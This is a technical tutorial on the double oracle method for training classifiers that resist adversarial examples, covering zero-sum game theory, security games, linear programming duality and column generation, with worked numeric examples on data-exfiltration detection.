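# The double oracle method for training classifiers that withstand attack

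## What the method is for and the game theory it needs

The double oracle method, which dates from 2003, solves two-player games in which the players have too many options to list. Each player starts with a few options, a computer solves the small game that these form, and each player then adds the one option that would have served it best. In machine learning, one player chooses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, knowing that the other player, an attacker, will alter inputs to defeat it. The first player may also choose a mixture of classifiers and draw one at random for each input, so that the attacker cannot tell in advance which one will judge the next message.

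Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Researchers demonstrated such examples against spam filters in 2004, and about a decade later against neural networks that classify images, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a set of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. A hundred of them were adversarial examples, which attackers had made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

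The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes its usual formulation as a two-player game in which the defender tries to minimise classification error and the adversary tries to maximise it. Double oracle starts from much the same formulation but returns a mixture of classifiers, whereas adversarial training normally returns a single classifier.

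### The terms, on a two-by-two game

Suppose an intruder wants to copy data out of a company's network. The intruder can send 3 gigabytes in one bulk transfer or 2 gigabytes through many small connections. The company has two classifiers and can run only one at a time. Classifier A catches only the bulk transfer, and classifier B catches only the small connections. The company's loss is the number of gigabytes that get out.

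| | Bulk transfer | Trickle |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 2 |
| Classifier B | 3 | 0 |

The company is the learner and wants a low loss, while the intruder is the attacker and wants a high one. The game is zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses.

A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as classifier A or a bulk transfer. The learner's best pure strategy is A, which loses 2 gigabytes to an attacker who knows about it and trickles. A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws. If the learner runs A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, a bulk transfer yields 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 gigabytes on average and a trickle yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the expected loss falls from 2 to 1.2 whatever the attacker does. The support of a mixture is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability in it,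 here A and B.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given mixture of the opponent's strategies. Against a learner who runs A and B equally often, the attacker's best response is the bulk transfer, which yields 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 1 for the trickle. There is always a pure best response, because an average over several strategies cannot beat the best of them. The method depends on this because each search for a best response then only has to find one classifier or one altered input, rather than a distribution over many.

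Write L(p, q) for the expected loss when the learner plays the mixture p and the attacker the mixture q. The pair is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone:

L(p, q′) ≤ L(p, q) ≤ L(p′, q) for every alternative p′ and q′.

In the example, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use a bulk transfer 40 percent of the time and a trickle 60 percent. Against this mix, each classifier loses 1.2 gigabytes on average. That is the value of the game, the expected loss when both players play optimally. It is the lowest loss the learner can guarantee and the highest the attacker can guarantee. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that these two are equal in every finite zero-sum game.

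Computing an exact equilibrium of a large game usually takes too long, so practitioners settle for an epsilon-equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy. If the learner above switches to an even split while the attacker stays at 40 and 60, the attacker could gain 0.3 by switching to bulk transfers and the learner could gain nothing, so the pair is a 0.3-equilibrium. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) shows that this approximation is useful because its expected loss is within epsilon of the expected loss at an exact equilibrium.

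The learner's equilibrium strategy protects it even against an attacker who doesn't calculate the best move. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) makes this point for a related game in which the defender chooses at random between classifiers with different thresholds. In that game, the equilibrium mixture minimises the greatest loss that any attacker can inflict, including one who merely runs an automated script.

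*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, for any single classifier, some mixture does better in the worst case against the attackers in its model. Without such a result, a single classifier could in principle be best. The proof builds the mixture by finding the optimal attack on the classifier, training a second classifier as a best response to that attack, and randomising between the two. Double oracle repeats roughly this step many times and lets the attacker randomise too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example of a randomised classifier against which every attack fails half the time. In both cases the attacker may know the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn, since an attacker who knew the draw would face a pure strategy.

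### Security games and strategy sets too large to list

Much of the practical experience with double oracle comes from security games. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes these as games in which a defender with limited resources protects a set of targets against an attacker who can observe the defender's strategy and plan around it. The attacker learns the mixture, such as how often guards staff each checkpoint, but not which checkpoints they will staff today. Los Angeles International Airport began using a system based on such a game in 2007 to randomise checkpoints on its approach roads, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used another since 2009. A spammer can observe a filter in much the same way, by sending test messages for a month and counting how many arrive.

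In a zero-sum game, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the learner's equilibrium mixture before moving, as Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*. That mixture already has the lowest possible loss against the worst reply, so the attacker can still expect no more than the value of the game. For example, an intruder who knows about the 60–40 split still gets 1.2 gigabytes. This is not guaranteed in games that are not zero-sum.

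Security games are hard to solve because each player can have an enormous number of pure strategies. Jain and colleagues studied where to place police checkpoints on city streets, using Mumbai after the 2008 attacks as their case. The defender's pure strategies are sets of streets to block, and the attacker's are routes to a target. On a toy network of 20 junctions, with a road between every pair, there are about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10^18 routes without loops. A table like the one above would need about 10^28 entries. The simplified road map of southern Mumbai is larger still, with more than 250 junctions and 600 streets. Sinha and colleagues cite a game for screening air passengers in which the defender has more than 10^33 strategies.

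A linear program can solve any zero-sum game whose table fits in a computer's memory, but these tables are too large. Most of their rows and columns are useless, such as the one for an attacker who drives round the city three times before turning towards the target. If the equilibrium has a small support, a table of a few dozen well-chosen rows and columns has the same solution as the full one. The hard part is then finding those rows and columns.

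### When a strategy is a vector of numbers

Classifiers make the counting problem worse because their settings and inputs are usually real numbers. *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions* (Šilhavý, 2019), a master's thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, starts with a very simple case. An attacker sends between 0 and 10 gigabytes over a connection, and the defender picks a threshold in the same range and stops any transfer that reaches it. (The defender can win this version by blocking everything, so a realistic one must also penalize the defender for blocking legitimate traffic.) The threshold and the transfer size can each be any real number in the range, so the payoff table has infinitely many rows and columns. Games that don't involve classifiers can have infinite tables too. In the patrolling games analysed in *Continuous Patrolling and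 Hiding Games* (Garrec, 2016), for example, the attacker picks a point and a time, and the patroller picks a continuous path.

The obvious remedy is to allow only a grid of values and solve the resulting finite game. This works for one threshold but quickly fails as features are added, because each one multiplies the number of grid points. Šilhavý calculates that 100 values for each of five features give 10^10 points, which take about 200 gigabytes to store. Even a small image has hundreds of pixels, each of them a feature. He describes double oracle as a kind of "smart discretization" because it adds only points that are best responses to the opponent's current mixture.

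Infinite games also pose a problem in principle, because some have only equilibria with infinite support, which no finite list can hold. Adam and colleagues give the result that, when the loss varies continuously with both players' choices and the sets of choices are closed and bounded, an epsilon-equilibrium with finite supports exists for every epsilon above zero. Finite lists of classifiers and altered inputs are therefore enough to approximate an equilibrium to any accuracy short of exact. Bounds on how long the lists must be exist only for special classes of games.

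### From robot paths to classifiers

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle method to plan paths for a robot that must cross a mapped building where an adversary has hidden sensors. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the adversary's are sensor placements. Once the adversary's mixed strategy is fixed, the robot's problem becomes an ordinary shortest-path search, which standard algorithms solve quickly. McMahan and colleagues used the term "oracle" for such a procedure, which takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response. The double oracle algorithm has an oracle for each side, while their simpler version had one only for the robot.

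On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole linear program took 8,713 seconds, while double oracle took 18.3 seconds over 30 rounds. Part of the difference arose because the solver ran short of memory on the large program. The smallest map, with 32 placements, is probably the fairer comparison. There the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds, so double oracle was still about 30 times faster. Searching for the robot's best-response paths took at least 90 percent of the running time.

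Others applied the algorithm to games of pursuit and evasion, and Jain and colleagues brought it to road networks in 2011. They proved that finding a best response was NP-hard for both players, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but double oracle still handled realistic instances. They judged that it needed improvement before the Mumbai police could use it. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) use double oracle to route vehicles past an adversary who cuts roads and bridges, and solve instances of realistic size in seconds to a few minutes. In *CAP-DO*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use solutions of earlier inspection games to choose the starting lists for a new one. They also note a 2017 extension that trains its best responses as policies and a 2024 result that double oracle can need very many rounds in the worst case.

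Two steps brought the method to classifiers: the extension to infinite games, where Adam and colleagues proved convergence when the loss is continuous, and the idea of treating the learner and the attacker as the players. Wang (2019) proposed the second in *Adversarial Machine Learning with Double Oracle*, a two-page paper for a doctoral consortium. Šilhavý tested it the same year with decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks, and found that the loop converged but that computing time grew fast with the number of features. Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to adversarial training of deep networks in *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*.

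Exact oracles are rarely available in this setting, because nobody can guarantee finding the best possible neural network for a given set of attacks, or the most damaging alteration of an image. The common workaround, shown in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), is to keep the same loop but train each response until training converges or a fixed number of steps has passed, and treat the result as an approximate best response.

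### The loop in five lines

1. **Start** with a short list of classifiers and a short list of altered inputs, at least one of each.
2. **Solve the restricted game** that the two lists form, which gives a mixture p for the learner and a mixture q for the attacker.
3. **Call both oracles**, searching beyond the lists for the classifier with the lowest expected loss against q and the altered input with the highest expected loss against p.
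4. **Compute the gap**, the attacker's best-response loss minus the learner's, and stop with p and q if it is at most epsilon or if the number of rounds has reached its cap.
5. **Extend the lists** with the new classifier and the new input, and go back to line 2.

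## Stating the classifier problem as a game that has a solution

Before running the loop, the designer must decide what the attacker may do, which classifiers the learner may use and how to measure the loss. A poor choice can leave the game without an equilibrium, or give it a value that is only weakly related to how often the classifier fails in use.

### What each player chooses

The simplest pure strategy for an attacker is a single point. In Šilhavý's game, the attacker picks any point in a box, where each coordinate is a feature such as the size of a transfer. If the classifier lets the point through, the attacker earns an amount that depends on the point. This suits an intruder who builds an attack from scratch, but is less suited to image data, where the attacker usually starts from an existing picture and can change it only slightly.

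For images, a pure strategy for the attacker usually moves each of N labelled examples by at most a fixed distance, and the loss is the average over the altered examples. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, write the attacker's mixed strategy as N separate distributions, one for each example. This is sufficient because the expected loss is also an average over examples, so it depends only on how often the attacker uses each alteration of each example. With three candidate alterations for each of 1,000 examples, the mixed strategy takes 3,000 probabilities, rather than one for each of the 3^1000 possible altered data sets.

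If the attacker instead picks one example and alters only that one, the game measures the learner's loss on the hardest examples rather than its average loss. A few bad labels can then dominate the result. For instance, if the same image appears twice with opposite labels, no mixture of classifiers can bring the game's value below 1/2.

The attacker can also choose a rule that turns any example into an altered one. If the rule is unrestricted, this is the same as choosing one perturbation per example. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) studies a version in which the rule is a generator, typically a neural network. A generator also works on new examples, but one of limited size may miss the worst alteration of some examples, which makes the value of the game look too favourable to the learner. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists in its general setting, but notes that a similar theorem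 for neural networks alone is hard to prove and holds only approximately.

The learner's pure strategy is the parameters of one classifier, such as the weights of a network with a fixed architecture or the splits of a decision tree of limited depth. Theory can sometimes reduce the number of classifiers the learner needs to consider. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* starts with every possible way of labelling a finite list of attacks, or about a million classifiers for 20 attacks. It proves that the learner loses nothing by using only 21 of them, each of which flags all attacks worth more than some threshold to the attacker. The proof assumes that the attacker's penalty for being detected is the same for every attack.

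### Which loss to use

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if both strategy sets are compact and the loss is continuous. For vectors of numbers, compact means closed and bounded. The set of points within a fixed distance of an example is compact if it includes its edge. The set of all possible network weights is unbounded, so the designer has to cap the weights. Without a cap, a learner that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its cross-entropy (a standard training loss that penalises low confidence in the right class) by scaling its weights up, so it never reaches a best response. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Games with Non-compact Strategy Sets* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague, points out that the convergence proof for double oracle can also fail without compactness, because a sequence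 of mixtures may have no convergent subsequence.

The zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, violates the other half of Glicksberg's condition because it jumps at the boundary between classes. Suppose a defender stops every transfer of 5 gigabytes or more. The attacker does better with 4.9 gigabytes than with 4.8, and better still with 4.99, but gets nothing at 5. So the attacker has no best response for an exact oracle to return.

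One way to guarantee a solution is to use a continuous loss, because Glicksberg's theorem then applies to neural networks with capped weights and continuous activation functions. For linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which penalises errors and narrow margins, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that its game even has a pure equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, the classifier puts no weight on non-robust features, the ones whose signal the attacker can reverse.

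The drawback is that a continuous loss is only a stand-in for the error rate. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* cites proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss when there is an attacker. It also shows that the learner does not need to randomise if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the parameter set is also convex. In that case, averaging the parameters of two classifiers gives a single classifier that does at least as well as a random choice between them. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether mixing appears to help.

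The other way out is to keep the zero-one loss and settle for an approximate equilibrium. The same paper proves that this works if the loss is bounded and, wherever it jumps as the input changes, takes the higher value. A designer can arrange this by counting an input exactly on the boundary as an error. In the transfer example, 5 gigabytes would then get through, and the attacker would have a best response. Under these conditions,

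inf over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of inf over p of L(p, q),

where inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that the learner can approach, even if it can't reach it. This is what it means for the game to have no duality gap. The learner can get as close as it likes to the same loss whether it commits to a mixture before the attacker moves or replies to the attacker's mixture.

An epsilon-equilibrium therefore exists for every epsilon above zero. An exact equilibrium exists if the learner can reach its infimum, which it always can when it chooses from a finite list of classifiers. If the set of classifiers is infinite, the learner may not be able to reach it, because the rule about boundary points that gives the attacker a best response can leave the learner without one.

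The theorem gives no bound on how many classifiers a near-optimal mixture needs. The value of the game may be high, and the best single classifier may do as well as any mixture. Finding the attacker's best response is usually NP-hard, according to the paper. The theorem also doesn't prove that double oracle converges with the zero-one loss, since the proof by Adam and colleagues requires a continuous loss. As a compromise, Šilhavý trained neural networks with cross-entropy but filled in the payoff table according to whether each classifier caught each attack.

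### One point and two classifiers

A small example shows why a learner may want to randomise between classifiers. A point of the positive class lies at (0.3, 0.3), and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.35. Classifier A answers "positive" if the first coordinate is above zero, and classifier B does so if the second is. The attacker can fool A by moving the point to (−0.05, 0.3) or B by moving it to (0.3, −0.05). Fooling both would require bringing both coordinates to zero, a move of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.424, which is more than the attacker is allowed.

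| Error | Move to (−0.05, 0.3) | Move to (0.3, −0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

Either classifier alone has a worst-case error of 1. If the learner uses A with probability a, the attacker fools whichever classifier is more likely, so the error is the larger of a and 1 − a. This error is lowest when a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The attacker has to randomise as well, because a learner who knew that the attack always lowered the first coordinate would use B and make no errors. When both players mix evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the value of this game is 1/2.

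Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this pattern into a general condition. For each example, they take the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time and subtract the largest probability that it can fool with a single alteration. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game of matching pennies. In the example it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. They prove that

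worst-case error of the mixture = average worst-case error of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

A mixture therefore beats the best single classifier only if its gap exceeds the average amount by which its members are worse than that classifier. Mixing near-copies of one classifier achieves nothing. The gap is also zero for classifiers with parallel boundaries, because the alteration that fools the most robust of the vulnerable classifiers also fools the other vulnerable ones.

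The value of 1/2 depends on the learner having only A and B to choose from. A classifier that answers "positive" if either coordinate is above zero would never err on this point, because the attacker would have to push both coordinates to zero or below. A linear classifier that checks whether the coordinates sum to more than zero is also safe, because its boundary is 0.424 away. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, for any mixture there is a deterministic vote among the same classifiers, with suitable weights and a suitable threshold, whose worst-case error is no higher. For M equally weighted classifiers, there are only M thresholds to test. The mixture still runs only one classifier per input, whereas a vote may have to run all of them.

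This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Proofs that an optimal classifier can be deterministic usually let the learner choose almost any function, including every such vote, while proofs that randomising helps often restrict the learner to a smaller family. With more than two classes, randomising can help even without that restriction. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions for which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error.

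### Attackers who wait for the draw or try again

The company should draw a classifier at random for each input, after the input has arrived, so that the attacker has to commit to an alteration before the draw. If the company instead draws a classifier on Monday and uses it all week, an attacker can probe it, find out which one is running and fool it every time.

An attacker who sends the same input repeatedly and needs only one success is a harder problem, which Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N. For the even mixture of A and B, this probability is below 0.1 percent after ten attempts.

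In this example the mixture ends up no worse than A or B alone, since an informed attacker fools either one on the first attempt. The mixture can be worse when A resists every permitted alteration of some input and B does not. A persistent attacker will eventually have an altered input classified by B, while a learner who always used A would be safe on that input.

The operator can use a secret key to make the draw depend on the input, so that the same input always goes to the same classifier. An attacker can evade this by changing the input slightly, so the operator also needs to limit attempts or penalize failures, for example by closing the sender's account. The expected loss per attempt is a reasonable measure when failure harms the attacker, as with a stolen account that the attacker can lose only once. It is the wrong measure when the attacker can retry without penalty and needs only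 one success, and a deterministic vote is then probably the better choice.

### False alarms

To stop the defender from winning by blocking everything, Šilhavý penalizes it for each benign point it rejects. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the attacker doesn't gain from false alarms. This makes the game harder to solve, since a linear program solves a finite zero-sum game in polynomial time, while nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for general-sum games.

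In this case the game can easily be made zero-sum. Let A(p, q) be the attacker's gain and F(p) the expected loss from false alarms, so that the learner's total loss is A(p, q) + F(p). Adding F(p) to the attacker's gain does not change how the attacker ranks its options, because F depends only on the learner's mixture. The new game is therefore zero-sum and has the same best responses and equilibria as the old one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* uses this equivalence, which also applies to Šilhavý's penalty. The conversion requires measuring the harm of a false alarm in the same units as the damage from an attack, but many organisations have only a limit on false alarms, such as blocking no more than 1 percent of legitimate mail.

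Šilhavý considers three ways to make the game zero-sum or nearly so. The first is to allow only classifiers whose own false-positive rate is below the limit. This keeps the game properly zero-sum, but few standard training methods can enforce it.

The second option is to limit the expected false-positive rate of the mixture, which adds one line to the linear program. The learner can then use an aggressive classifier occasionally. Suppose the benign transfers are 3 and 5 gigabytes, the attacker's gain is the amount of data it gets out, and the limit is 50 percent. If each threshold has to meet the limit, the learner can set it no lower than just above 3, and it loses about 3 gigabytes. If only the mixture has to meet the limit, the learner can set the threshold at 1.875 with probability 3/8, just above 3 with probability 1/4 and just above 5 with probability 3/8. The expected false-positive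 rate is still 50 percent, but the attacker gets only about 1.9 gigabytes on average.

This version makes the learner's oracle harder to build, because the best response may have to be a mixture of classifiers. If the attacker always sends 5 gigabytes and the false-alarm limit is 25 percent, any threshold that catches the attack also rejects at least half of the benign transfers. The best response is to use such a threshold half the time and accept everything otherwise. Ordinary training returns a single classifier, which may be one that catches slightly more attacks but raises many more false alarms.

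The limit can also make the first restricted game impossible to solve. In Šilhavý's example, the benign points are −2 and 2, the attacker's first point is 0, and the limit is 10 percent. Any threshold that catches 0 also rejects 2, so its false-positive rate is at least 50 percent. If the learner's list contains only such a classifier, the learner must always play it, and the linear program has no solution. The list should therefore start with a classifier that accepts everything, so that the learner can use the other classifier up to 20 percent of the time.

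The third option adds a penalty to the objective, so the learner minimises its loss plus a constant C times the expected false-positive rate. (Šilhavý's printed formula has a minus sign, which would reward false alarms.) The program then always has a solution, and the game has the zero-sum form derived above. But C is hard to choose without running tests or knowing the problem well. Šilhavý left this version out and ran his experiments with the limit on the mixture.

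### Test problems with known answers

Šilhavý's test problems are useful because their exact values are known. The attacker picks a point with one to five coordinates, each between 0 and 10, and can gain up to 10. He used three functions for the gain and placed the benign data differently for each:

- **Linear:** the gain is the average of the coordinates, and the benign points cluster near 1 in every coordinate, far from the attacker's best point.
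- **One maximum:** the gain peaks in the middle of the box, and clusters of benign points near the corners partly surround the peak.
- **Two maxima:** the gain has two peaks on the diagonal, with the benign points between them.

The limit on the mixture's expected false-positive rate was 0.01 throughout. To find the exact values, Šilhavý wrote a special linear program that allows the learner any rejection rule. Rejecting a point where there is no benign data adds no false positives, so the learner always does it. The attacker can therefore evade rejection only by copying a benign point exactly, which leaves the program to compute how often to reject each benign point.

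The one-dimensional linear problem, for example, has 10 benign points, the most valuable of which is worth 1.5512 to the attacker. Rejecting that point 10 percent of the time uses up the whole false-positive allowance, since 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01. The attacker then expects 0.9 × 1.5512 ≈ 1.396, which is the value of the game.

| Dimensions | Linear | One maximum | Two maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.396 | 7.119 | 0.791 |
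| 2 | 2.003 | 6.224 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 1.842 | 5.958 | 0.871 |
| 4 | 1.849 | 5.735 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 1.717 | 5.280 | 0.542 |

The slowest of these took about a second to compute. The solution is useless as a classifier because it completely overfits the benign data. It would reject a legitimate transfer that differed by one byte from those in the data. The values are still a good benchmark, since no mixture of ordinary classifiers can have a lower worst-case loss on the same data within the same limit. If a double oracle run gives a lower loss, its attacker must have missed a stronger attack. The columns do not show the effect of dimension alone, because the number of benign points also changes from row to row.

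### Equilibrium or leader and follower

In most of Šilhavý's experiments the attacker's final mixture had fewer than 10 points, and in almost half it had only one, while the learner usually mixed tens or hundreds of classifiers. He took this to suggest that the problem resembles a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the learner commits to a mixture and the attacker replies after observing it. This describes most deployed classifiers fairly well. But in a zero-sum game the learner can guarantee the same loss whether the attacker moves simultaneously or after observing the mixture, and false alarms don't change this as long as the penalty for them depends only on the learner's choice.

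The two models give different answers when the attacker has costs that don't benefit the learner. Suppose trickling takes effort worth 1 gigabyte to the intruder, who can send 3 gigabytes in bulk or trickle out 2. Classifier A catches bulk transfers. In equilibrium, the company runs it 80 percent of the time and loses 1.2 gigabytes on average. If the company instead commits publicly to running A 79 percent of the time, the intruder expects 0.63 gigabytes from a bulk transfer and 0.58 from trickling, after subtracting the effort. The intruder chooses the bulk transfer, and the company loses only 0.63 gigabytes on average.

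The commitment helps only if the attacker sees it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that a defender is often unsure whether attackers are watching. The company would lose 1.58 gigabytes to an intruder who had not watched and happened to trickle, which is more than the equilibrium loss. A leader-follower model is therefore the better choice when the attacker has substantial costs of its own and can reliably observe the mixture. Otherwise the zero-sum equilibrium, which double oracle computes, is safer.

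## Running the loop: the restricted game, the two best responses and column generation

Each round of double oracle solves one small linear program and calls the two oracles. The program's solution gives the two mixtures and the weight each training example should have, and it shows whether a new strategy is worth adding.

### The algorithm line by line

Let C be the learner's list of classifiers and A the attacker's list of attacks (altered inputs or altered data sets). L(c, a) is the loss of classifier c on attack a, L(c, q) is its expected loss against the attacker's mixture q, and L(p, a) is the expected loss of the learner's mixture p on attack a. In this notation, the loop outlined earlier is the algorithm of Adam and colleagues with an iteration cap added:

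1. Choose C, A, a tolerance epsilon and an iteration cap, and store L(c, a) for every pair in a table.
2. Solve the restricted game for the mixtures p and q and its value v.
3. Call the learner's oracle on q to get a classifier c*.
4. Call the attacker's oracle on p to get an attack a*.
5. Return p, q and the gap, L(p, a*) − L(c*, q), if the gap is at most epsilon or this was the last permitted round.
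6. Add c* to C if L(c*, q) is below v, and add a* to A if L(p, a*) is above v. Fill in the new entries of the table and go back to line 2.

Lines 3 and 4 both use the mixtures from line 2, so the two oracles can run in parallel. Adam and colleagues add both responses in every round. However, a response whose payoff only equals v cannot improve the current solution, and leaving it out keeps the lists short.

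With exact oracles, L(c*, q) ≤ v ≤ L(p, a*), because each oracle searches a set that includes its own player's list. An approximate oracle can return a worse strategy than one already on the list, in which case line 5 should use the listed strategy instead.

With 40 classifiers and 40 attacks, the table has 1,600 entries, and adding one of each requires only 81 more. Storing the old entries matters when each one takes a lot of computation. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) store old entries because they have to simulate matches between two teams to estimate each one.

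### The restricted game as a linear program

Suppose the lists hold m classifiers and n attacks. The learner needs probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that

minimise v

subject to p₁L(c₁, aᵢ) + … + pₘL(cₘ, aᵢ) ≤ v for every listed attack aᵢ,

p₁ + … + pₘ = 1, and every pⱼ ≥ 0.

Each of the n inequalities keeps the expected loss on one attack at or below v, so minimising v gives the mixture with the lowest worst-case loss over the listed attacks.

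The company runs classifier A with probability a and classifier B with probability b, so the inequalities are 3b ≤ v for the bulk transfer and 2a ≤ v for the trickle. The solution is a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and v = 1.2, as before.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. A dual variable measures how fast the best achievable v rises as its constraint becomes harder to meet. Suppose a bulk transfer gets out an extra 0.1 gigabytes whichever classifier is running. Its constraint becomes 3b + 0.1 ≤ v, the company moves to a = 0.62, and v rises from 1.2 to 1.24. The dual variable is therefore 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. The same calculation for the trickle gives 0.6. These are the probabilities of the bulk transfer and the trickle in the intruder's equilibrium mixture.

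This holds for any restricted game. Let q₁, …, qₙ be any probabilities for the listed attacks. Since the expected loss on each attack is at most v, so is the average of these losses with weights q. That average is L(p, q), which cannot be lower than the loss of the best listed classifier against q. So every q proves a lower limit on v, and the dual program looks for the highest such limit:

maximise w

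subject to q₁L(cⱼ, a₁) + … + qₙL(cⱼ, aₙ) ≥ w for every listed classifier cⱼ,

q₁ + … + qₙ = 1, and every qᵢ ≥ 0.

This is the attacker's problem of finding the mixture that guarantees the highest loss. The best w equals the best v by the duality theorem of linear programming, and for finite games this equality is von Neumann's minimax theorem.

The program needs to call the solver only once per round, because the dual variables from one player's solution give the other player's mixture. Jain and colleagues solve for the defender's mixture and read the attacker's from the dual variables. McMahan and colleagues write their one-sided version from the adversary's point of view and read the robot's mixture from the dual variables. Some solvers return these variables with a minus sign, so it helps to check that they are non-negative and sum to 1.

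### New classifiers as columns, new attacks as rows

In the learner's program, each classifier is a variable with its own column of coefficients, and each attack is a constraint with its own row. (The company's payoff table had the classifiers as rows, so the program transposes it.) The full game would have a column for every possible classifier and a row for every possible attack, but the restricted game keeps only a few of each.

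Leaving out a classifier fixes its probability at zero. Whether this hurts the learner depends on the classifier's reduced cost, L(c, q) − v, which is negative if the classifier does better against the attacker's current mixture than the learner's mixture does. Suppose the company finds a classifier that lets 1 gigabyte through in either case. Its reduced cost is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it is worth adding. The company then runs it all the time and v falls to 1.

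Adding a classifier that loses 1.5 gigabytes to a bulk transfer and 1.1 to a trickle would not lower v, even though its worst case is better than A's (2) or B's (3). Against the intruder's mixture it loses 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.26 gigabytes, which is more than the current v of 1.2. So a learner's oracle that trains for worst-case performance, rather than for low loss against q, may return classifiers that don't lower v.

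Leaving out an attack removes a constraint, which does harm if the learner's current mixture violates it, meaning that L(p, a) is above v. Suppose the intruder finds a third method that gets 1 gigabyte past A and 2 past B. Against the 60–40 mixture it yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 gigabytes. Once the company adds this constraint to the original program, its best choice is to run A two-thirds of the time, and v rises to 4/3.

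New columns can only lower v or leave it unchanged, and new rows can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Optimisers call the search for the column with the lowest reduced cost "pricing". Since v is the same for every candidate, the cheapest column is the learner's best response to q. Likewise, the most violated row is the attacker's best response to p. The gap is the sum of the two improvements:

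gap = [L(p, a*) − v] + [v − L(c*, q)].

If it is zero, the current mixture violates none of the missing constraints and no missing variable could lower v, so the solution to the small program also solves the full one. This is why Jain and colleagues say that double oracle corresponds exactly to column and constraint generation in linear programming.

McMahan and colleagues' one-sided version, which includes every sensor placement from the start, applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting up large linear programs. The double oracle version was faster on all seven of their test problems, especially those with many placements, even though its oracle for the adversary checked every placement in turn. They attribute the speedup to memory, because few placements enter the double oracle's mixtures and its program has to represent the costs of fewer placements. On the finest map,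 each placement needs a list of 269 × 226 × 16 costs, nearly a million, and 32 such lists take about 236 megabytes.

The link to linear programming depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extends the loop to any number of players and any payoffs, but each round then requires finding an equilibrium of a general finite game, which is much harder than solving a linear program.

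### The same technique in security games and boosting

Column generation reached security games through the scheduling of US air marshals. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (2010), Jain, Kardeş and colleagues treated each assignment of marshals to tours of flights as a pure strategy. With ten marshals, 100 flights and three flights per tour, there are up to 100,000 tours and more than 10^43 ways to choose ten of them. The algorithm starts with a few assignments and adds the new one with the lowest reduced cost. The reduced cost is a sum of separate terms for the flights, so a fast network-flow algorithm can find the best new assignment without listing them all.

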